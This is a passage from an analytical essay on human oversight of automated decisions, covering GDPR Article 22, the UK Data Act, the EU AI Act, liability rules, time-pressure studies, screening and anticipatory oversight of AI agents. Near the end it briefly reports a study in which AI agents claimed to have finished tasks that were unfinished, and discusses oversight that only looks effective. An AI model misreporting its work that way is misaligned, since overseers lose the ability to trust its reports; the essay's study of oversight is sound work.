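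In practice, longer exchanges may also tend to make attribution harder. Chiodo and colleagues argue for this from the structure of the process. They report no experiment in which investigators try to trace errors under different designs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) recommends interaction logs, audit trails and clearly assigned responsibility from data collection to deployment. A log records the software's questions and who answered them. An investigator also needs the decision rule and a copy of the software that she can run, so a log alone doesn't ensure precise attribution, although Liu and Xu expect it to. With all three, she can replay the decision to see which answers would have changed the result alone and which would have changed it only in combination with others.

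Assigned roles help when a replay gives no clear result. The bank can decide in advance that the provider answers for the wording of the questions, the credit committee for the rule and the officer for her replies. The upholsterer then knows whom to ask, even if nobody can calculate how much each party contributed. Assigning these roles doesn't establish that any party deserves blame.

The bank could also show the officer the result at the end, with the answers that led to it, and let her change it before the letter goes out. The steps would stay readable, and an identifiable person would make the final decision. But she may confirm every result out of habit, and then her signature would make her look more influential than she was. The bank can check for this by including refusals it knows to be wrong and seeing whether she changes them.

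## What the law requires of human review, explanation and liability

The legal effect of the officer's signature depends on which law the upholsterer relies on. Under European data protection law, the upholsterer has extra rights if no human really took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act regulates a credit-scoring system whether or not a human takes part. Liability law helps her only if it covers the kind of loss she suffered.

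### Was a human really involved?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

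The article covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which gives a bank a reason to add an officer. If a human really makes the decision, the bank owes none of these safeguards. European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so the officer who can only stop a letter would not qualify.

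In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court said Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include a credit score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which met the second condition, and the lender drew "strongly" on it, which met the third.

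The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't have the information.

In the SCHUFA ruling, the court treated the score itself as the decision, at a point in the process where no human was involved. It did not examine what anyone at the bank did with the score. Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless read the ruling as establishing that a decision remains automated when a human merely monitors it, which may be correct as a matter of law. They also write that the court found SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, but the court made no such finding and left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

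The ruling also depends on how the lender uses the score. The score counts as a decision because the German court had found that banks nearly always followed it, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023). If the upholsterer's bank regularly lent to people with low scores, the same score from the same provider might not count as a decision. A provider therefore has a reason to find out how its customers' staff use its scores, since its legal duties can depend on it.

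### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and its rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, although tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank therefore loses less than a German one by admitting that its refusals are automated, so it has less reason to deny it.

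The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed criteria in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under these criteria, the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it. She must consider the relevant facts and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. She must also review every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because decisions about some people would go unchecked.

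On these criteria a veto that the officer could have used, but didn't consider using, would not count. Neither would the work of the credit committee that set the software's limits. The ICO reasons that design happens too long before any particular decision to alter it. (If people set a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO regards the decision as theirs. A model that evaluates someone's finances is different.)

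The draft also causes difficulty for the bank whose software asks the officer a series of questions. The ICO says a decision remains automated when a human only enters the data and the system then decides. An officer who reports that the spring contract is likely to come again, but cannot review the result, may only be entering data, even though her answer determined whether the upholsterer got the loan. Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction as the safest way to avoid Article 22. In Britain, letting the officer change the result at the end would probably be safer still.

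An automated refusal is still an automated decision if a person reviews it only after the applicant complains. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision and can take it outside the rules on automated decisions, from human intervention, a safeguard for someone who has already received an automated decision.

The ICO found that token review was common in recruitment. Most of the employers it engaged with thought their software only supported decisions, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. In one case study, the software graded candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every application, but read the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the red candidates had received solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. The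 successful candidates may have had a human decision.

This seems the right result, but a rejected candidate would struggle to prove it, because she can see that a manager signed the email but not how long the manager spent on her answers. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part. That record would help if it showed more than a name and a time. The ICO lets employers choose between real review of every candidate and the safeguards for automated decisions.

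The Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Giving someone a stop button would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of this category, even if nobody ever pressed it.

The British test could still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 and had not published the final guidance by mid-August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is due in 2027. Ministers can also specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

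California's September 2026 law on AI-only dismissals raises a similar question. A manager who confirms a dismissal in ten seconds has taken part in it, so the protection for employees depends on how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as AI-only.

### Effective oversight under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does.

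Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

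These duties apply to the bank whose manager approves one override in fifty. Its officer has an override button but little authority, and under Article 26 this is the bank's failing. The duties to safeguard people's rights under the GDPR and the AI Act fall on organisations, although Chiodo and colleagues describe them as onerous duties on the human. Article 14 describes what oversight is for and what the overseer must be able to do, but it doesn't make the officer legally responsible for doing it.

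The weakness is that a system can make good oversight possible without anyone providing it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum error-detection rate or a minimum review time per file. A provider could supply a clear interface and guidance on automation bias, and the bank could train its officers, but they might still sign off on every file. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

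Chiodo and colleagues want official guidance to specify which computational design each legal duty requires. For organisations that want to avoid making solely automated decisions, they recommend at least endpoint action and preferably involved interaction. Requiring a bank to state whether its officer can change the result would help. Making involved interaction the legal ideal would be a mistake, because a provider could comply by adding questions that meet the definition but make no use of the officer's judgement. A test of whether the officer catches planted errors would be harder to pass through formal compliance alone.

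The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four versions of the officer's job.

| The officer's part | GDPR, Article 22 | UK test in the ICO's draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only stop a refusal | Automated | Automated | Inadequate if nobody can reverse the refusal |
| Reads each file and chooses the outcome | Human decision | Human decision | Adequate if she has training, authority and support |
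| Could choose, but almost always follows the score | The score itself may be the decision | Automated if she doesn't really review the file | Depends on what the provider and bank did about automation bias |
| Answers factual questions but can't review the result | Unclear | Probably automated | Inadequate if nobody can reverse the refusal |

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

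### What must be explained?

A person who has received an automated decision can use Article 15 of the GDPR to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerned a woman who was refused a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says she was refused despite having a good credit score.

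The judgment requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough. The explanation must be concise and easily accessible, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, and it must let the person affected understand which of their data the company used and how.

A bank that asked a language model to write a plausible justification for each refusal would not meet the "actually applied" standard, however clear the letter was. It is harder to say whether an approximation such as LIME would meet it. LIME can supply the kind of "what if" information that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, but if two approximations give different main reasons, the bank would need some evidence for the reason it sends.

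Companies often reply that their method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which considers the company's interest in secrecy when deciding how much the applicant may see. The judges also held that the GDPR rules out laws like Austria's, which normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

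The GDPR guarantees this information "at least" for automated decisions covered by Article 22, so the right is less certain when a person decides. If the bank gives the upholsterer's file to an officer who really decides, the upholsterer may lose her clearest claim to an explanation, even though there is now more to explain. A bank that wanted to disclose as little as possible would therefore have a reason to claim that its officers decide everything. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic where the score is decisive.

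Article 86 of the AI Act should close much of the gap. It applies to decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most kinds of high-risk system, even if the decision isn't solely automated. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For the upholsterer, the explanation should include how the score affected the decision, whether the officer could depart from it, and the main reasons for the refusal.

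She would have to consider that the refusal harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, which is easier to argue for discrimination than for a lost van. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The bank can describe the officer's reasons, but if the provider has never said how the score treats irregular income, the bank may be able to say little about the system's role. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but since it covers only high-risk systems, she probably can't use it before December 2027 either.

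In Britain, as Arnold & Porter emphasise, the rules apply to the organisation that uses an output to make a decision about someone, whoever built the tool. A bank therefore cannot send a person who wants an explanation to its supplier. When it signs the contract with that supplier, it should obtain the information it will need to explain its decisions.

### Who pays?

The upholsterer's best route to compensation in the EU may be the GDPR. Article 82 lets a person claim for financial or other damage caused by an infringement. Once she has shown the infringement and the damage it caused, a company can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If several companies were responsible, each is liable for all of the damage, so she doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the provider contributed more. A company that pays her in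 full can then recover a share from the others.

But her claim does require an infringement of the GDPR. If the bank made an automated decision without a valid exception, that is an infringement. If a properly trained officer read her file and misjudged it, the refusal may be wrongful under the bank's rules without infringing the GDPR. Real human review can therefore weaken her claim, though it also makes a wrongful refusal less likely.

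The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own, so the upholsterer can't use it to seek compensation over her loan. A patient could use it if faulty diagnostic software wrongly classified them as healthy and they were harmed as a result.

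Suppose the patient's cancer grew for a year because of that error. She would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
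- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules partly address the problem of opaque systems, because a company that keeps poor records, or refuses to produce them, strengthens the claimant's case. They should also cover some harms from systems that learn, because a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defence.

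Token review by a doctor gives the manufacturer little protection here. If the doctor's carelessness and a defective product both contributed to a patient's injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the same amount. It can only try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where the human operator takes the blame for the system's failure.

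EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if her country is late, she may have to use the old rules until its parliament acts.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It could have helped with harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain subject to each country's ordinary rules on fault and proof.

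### The asbestos analogy

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that British courts could deal with involved interaction as they dealt with claims over mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had worked for several employers who negligently exposed them to asbestos, and doctors could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. Under the usual rule that a claimant must prove who caused her injury, every employer would have escaped liability.

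In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception to the usual rule on proving causation. It held an employer liable if its negligence had materially increased a worker's risk of mesothelioma. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the court held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament changed this through the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a mesothelioma victim recover full damages from any one responsible employer. That employer can then claim contributions from the others.

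Suppose a victim's damages are £200,000 and one employer was responsible for 30% of the exposure. Under *Barker* it owes £60,000. If the other employers have gone bankrupt and no insurer can be found, the victim gets nothing more. Under the Act, the same employer owes the full £200,000 and bears the risk that it can't recover the other £140,000.

For a harmful decision, Chiodo and colleagues would ask who had materially increased the risk. That could be a company that gave the human too little training, overworked her, or used badly biased training data. This approach would appeal to the upholsterer because neither the bank nor the provider could defend itself by saying that the exchange between the officer and the software was too tangled to reconstruct.

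The analogy has several problems. In the asbestos cases, the employers had all exposed workers to the same substance, so courts could compare them by the length and intensity of exposure. Biased data and a tired officer do harm in different ways, so courts have no common unit for dividing the risk between them. *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) is a closer English case. A premature baby lost most of his sight after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen, but several other conditions common in premature babies could also have caused the loss. The House of Lords refused to treat the oxygen as the cause merely because it had added to the risk, and *Fairchild* left that decision standing. A court that followed *Wilsher* would probably refuse to extend the *Fairchild* exception to a mixture of bad data, a confusing screen and a careless answer.

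*Fairchild* also depended on negligence. It helps when several parties were at fault and nobody can tell whose fault caused the harm. It would not help the upholsterer if the provider and the bank both took reasonable care, which is the case that most resembles a responsibility gap. English courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so her claim might fail before causation became an issue.

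The exception might not protect the operator either. An officer who answered carelessly has also increased the risk of a wrongful refusal, and under the 2006 rule she could in theory owe the whole sum. In practice the upholsterer would sue the bank, which is usually liable for its employees' negligence. But if the aim is to avoid scapegoats, a better statute would make the companies liable to the victim and limit what they can recover from their staff.

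The proposal would be more promising if its exception were limited to cases where a decision cannot be replayed because the company failed to keep the software or the log. The company would then bear the uncertainty it created, much as a manufacturer does under the new directive when it fails to disclose evidence. In many other cases, an investigator can replay the decision and find out which answers mattered, so ordinary causation rules are enough.

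### A driver, a manufacturer and a jury

An American jury has divided fault between a person and the maker of an automated system. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

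Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so had overridden the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads unsuitable for it and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

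Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict reflects one jury's view of one set of facts, and other courts don't have to follow its percentages.

The jury plainly thought McGee should have been watching the road, but it still held Tesla liable for its design and warnings. The outcome differed from the Uber case, where only the operator faced criminal charges, although a civil jury and a criminal prosecutor have different jobs. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, as *Barker* did, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims full compensation if its product was defective, and would itself have to pursue the driver for a contribution.

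## How sector and time pressure should shape the design

A loan officer can have full legal authority to change a refusal and still lack the time to find out whether she should. A bank can estimate how serious this problem is with a simple ratio:

time ratio = time available per case / time needed for an independent check

An independent check starts from the evidence and doesn't rely on the system's recommendation. If the officer gets 400 files in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each. If she needs six minutes to open the tax return, add up the year's income and compare it with the repayments, she can properly check at most 80 files, or 20%, and only if she ignores the other 320. If she spends 72 seconds on every file, she may not properly check any of them.

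The bank then has to give her fewer files, find a shorter check that still catches errors, or choose which files she reads. Choosing files by risk can help a lot. Suppose 20 of the 400 decisions are wrong. A random 80 files would include four of them on average. If the bank can rank files so that the top 80 include 15, she could catch almost four times as many errors in the same time.

Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. An officer who can check only 20% of the files would miss that target with either system.

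Ranking by risk is also difficult because people may do badly on the very cases it sends them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's suggested answers helped people considerably when it was right but did not help meaningfully when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A bank that sends its officer the doubtful files should probably hide the score until she has formed a view.

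Even a ratio above 1 only makes a check possible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker chooses to spend checking AI output, and she checks less when she expects fewer errors. On the model's main assumptions, a worker who knows the true error rate adjusts her checking so that the same share of all outputs ends up wrong and unnoticed, whether the system errs in 2% of cases or 30%. If an officer believes the rate is 2% when it is really 10%, about five times as many errors will get past her as if she knew the true rate. That multiple depends on an assumed relationship between time and detection. The bank can correct a false belief about the error rate much more cheaply than it can hire staff.

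The ratio also leaves out how much harm an unchecked error does, which depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. The bank can still lend to the upholsterer next week, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Severity matters too, since a refused phone contract may be hard to reverse but does less harm than a missed cancer. A model with a 1% error rate wrongs 10,000 people in a million decisions, though that volume also makes patterns easier to spot. People who can contest decisions about them contribute their own time and knowledge. If 20 of the 400 applicants complain, checking their files takes two hours. Contesting a decision helps only those who know that something is wrong and can wait for an answer.

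### What people do in a hurry

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its recommendation from the start, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A third group had no AI help, and a fourth received a mixture.

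In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers on the screen. The timers did not significantly increase reliance on bad advice, but people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. This made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare, so in the second experiment 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any. In the table, a second-best medicine counts as half right for accuracy, and flawed advice means a wrong or second-best recommendation.

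| When the advice appeared | Timers? | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |
| Never | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| Never | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |

When the advice came with the puzzle, time pressure significantly increased how often people followed flawed advice, but their accuracy hardly fell because most of the advice was good. A bank that tracked only its officers' overall accuracy could therefore miss a large increase in the errors they accept. People under time pressure took 14 seconds longer when they answered before seeing the advice. In an exploratory analysis, this delay seemed worthwhile for people who relied heavily on the AI system. They got 70% of hard puzzles right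 when they answered first and 55% when they didn't.

The puzzles put all the relevant information on the screen, and no real patient suffered from a mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 trained pathology experts on a task closer to their work. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then did so again at least two weeks later with AI predictions. Half of the estimates in each round had a time limit. The predictions improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger, and the experts gave the AI system's figure more weight. More experienced experts depended on the AI system less.

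Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which people gave their own answer first, and having less time to reconsider it usually made them rely less on the AI system. People in a hurry may tend to keep the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the machine's. This would explain much of these findings, though nobody has established it. If it is true, the case for showing the operator the evidence first is strongest when she has little time.

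### Loans, benefits and insurance claims

A loan decision doesn't have to be made in 72 seconds. The upholsterer would gladly wait until Thursday for the right answer, so the ratio of 0.2 results from the bank's staffing. Gaube and colleagues list available time and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, and an officer can't decide for herself how much time she has. The bank also has time to ask the upholsterer why some of her months are empty. She knows the reason, the officer can recognise a good answer, and if the loan is refused, the upholsterer can still get the van through a later appeal.

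Benefits are similar in most respects, except that waiting does more harm. A claimant whose payments stop on Monday may miss the rent on Friday, and winning an appeal two months later may not get the flat back. The agency can deal with this without speeding up its reviews, by continuing the payments until someone has checked the file. It will sometimes pay people who don't qualify, but it can often recover the money, whereas a claimant may never recover from losing her home.

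An insurer's management can reduce the review of claims to almost nothing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total. If a proper check takes only one minute, the doctors would have needed 5,000 hours, and the ratio of time spent to time needed was 0.02.

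Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software did simple matching and was not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. The harm may well be smaller for these reasons, though a patient can still be left with the bill. It is still unclear what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds. If a matching rule is good enough to decide these claims, the insurer could say openly that a rule decides them, take responsibility for the rule, and have doctors spend their time on the claims that patients contest.

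### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct some of that effort to women at higher risk. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that their reading workload fell by 44% and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

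Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused illness. The trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women, therefore used interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (The Lancet, January 2026), reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

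Screening with AI support led to 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.41). The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. AI-supported screening also detected more of the cancers present, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of people without cancer.

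These results are much better than one might expect from the small experiment in which wrong AI suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy. The two studies measured different things. MASAI measured how well the whole arrangement worked, including cases where the software was right, and it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. Its results also don't support leaving low-scoring images unread, because at least one radiologist read every image.

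A risk score can only direct attention to cancers that it detects. In a retrospective study of the software, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Some of the low-scoring cancers may have been invisible at the time. A second reader might have found others, but the triage rule no longer assigns a second reader to low-scoring images. The screening programme should answer for that rule and for where it set the threshold, and the radiologist for how she read the image.

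### Driving and weapons

When a car brakes in an emergency, its occupant has no time to check anything, and the alert in the Uber crash came too late to help. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person can still influence emergency braking by setting its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the lack of time by changing who is responsible for the driving. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but still has other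 duties, such as having insurance.

The user may also have to take over the driving. The car must then warn her clearly, give her enough time to prepare, and cope safely if she doesn't respond. Once that period ends, she is responsible for the driving again. The Act therefore links her legal duty to the time she has, which the law on credit decisions doesn't do. It would not have protected the operator in Tempe, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch the road.

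If the car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation. The user's criminal liability doesn't simply pass to the company, and nobody is convicted of careless driving. The company does commit a crime if it conceals important safety information. An insurer normally compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

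Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still disagree about what a human must decide before a weapon uses force. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be limited in targets, area and duration, and supervised by a human who can intervene in time.

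Defenders of the flexible standard argue that a commander exercises judgement when she chooses the target type, the area and the period of operation, and that a ship under missile attack can't wait for someone to approve each interception. This is convincing for intercepting missiles but much less so for attacking people, because the most important fact, such as a surrender, may arise after the commander's last decision. The soldiers in Sparrow's example laid down their weapons when the aircraft was already in the air. A person should therefore make the final choice as close to the time of the attack as possible and be able to call it off afterwards. If her superiors leave her too little time because they want more strikes per hour, they are doing what the bank did with its 400 files, with results that no appeal can repair.

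### Agents that take many small actions

A software agent can create the same shortage of time in an ordinary office. Baum and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on anticipatory oversight, imagine the leader of a university research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests. If she had to approve every item, she might as well do the work herself, but if she stepped in only when something looked wrong, she could miss harm that builds up gradually. For example, over one week the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice.

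Anticipatory oversight, the proposed alternative, has four steps:

1. **Specify.** She writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her.
2. **Let it act.** The agent works within those conditions without asking her to approve each step.
3. **Inspect.** She reads the records of what it did and looks for patterns across many actions.
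4. **Revise.** Having noticed the students, she adds that requests for supervision take priority over press interviews, or that the agent must refer them to her.

She doesn't need to think of everything in advance. Inspection is useful partly because it reveals commitments that she hadn't thought to write down.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where this can fail. The examples in the table apply their categories to the secretary agent.

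| Failure | What it could look like | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never mentions that supervision matters | The group leader |
| Translation | She does, but the software turns her instruction into something the agent can't use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has a usable rule against sharing unpublished work and forwards a manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals | The group leader if she didn't look, the provider if the records were unreadable |

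More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. Even if nothing failed in any of these ways, the group leader still owes the student an account, because on Kiener's view strict answerability doesn't depend on fault. The analysis covers one person supervising her own agents and doesn't yet extend to an organisation as principal, so applying it to a bank's credit committee is a reasonable guess that needs more argument.

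The most serious objection is that this paperwork creates an illusion of control. A company could write a good set of conditions and file an inspection report every week without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept this risk and claim only that their framework makes the illusion easier to identify. They say nobody should deploy a system yet if it can't meet the framework's requirements.

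The time ratio makes the objection harder to dismiss. An agent that handles 40 items an hour produces 320 in a working day. If the group leader spends half an hour inspecting them at a minute each, she reads 30. If one action in 50 is wrong, a random 30 would include a wrong one less than half the time. She needs software that groups the agent's actions, for example by showing what share of requests it declined from students and from journalists. She also needs records that don't come from the agent itself. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the system's state showed that they hadn't. An easy test would be to send the agent a few invented requests and see whether it follows the conditions.

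Recent data suggest that many people stop approving individual steps. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In March, the company said that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

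These figures come from one company and cover one product. They fit a change from approving steps to watching for trouble, but they don't show whether the approvals were careful or the interruptions useful. Perhaps 93% of the requests deserved approval. Some deployers allow agents less freedom. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

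Frequent contact with an agent doesn't prove that someone is overseeing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the available time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI system. When short of time, they cared more about finishing than about how the system had produced the output. Some described carrying on an exchange without really thinking about its content. Participants sometimes checked less on purpose and sometimes did so without noticing. A log full of human replies may therefore make the oversight look much better than it was.

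### Choosing a design

No published experiment appears to compare the main designs at different time ratios, so the table's guidance is inferred from the studies and cases above.

| Design | When it fits | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several real queries | There is time to think about each answer, and the operator or decision subject knows things the software doesn't | The operator for her answers, the provider for the questions, the deployer for the decision rule |
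| One final choice | The ratio is at least 1, and the operator can see all the evidence before the recommendation | The operator for the choice, the deployer for her workload and authority |
| A stop control | Doing nothing is safe, and the operator has time to notice the problem | The operator for a stop she had a fair chance to make, the deployer for staffing and alerts, the provider for a control that works |
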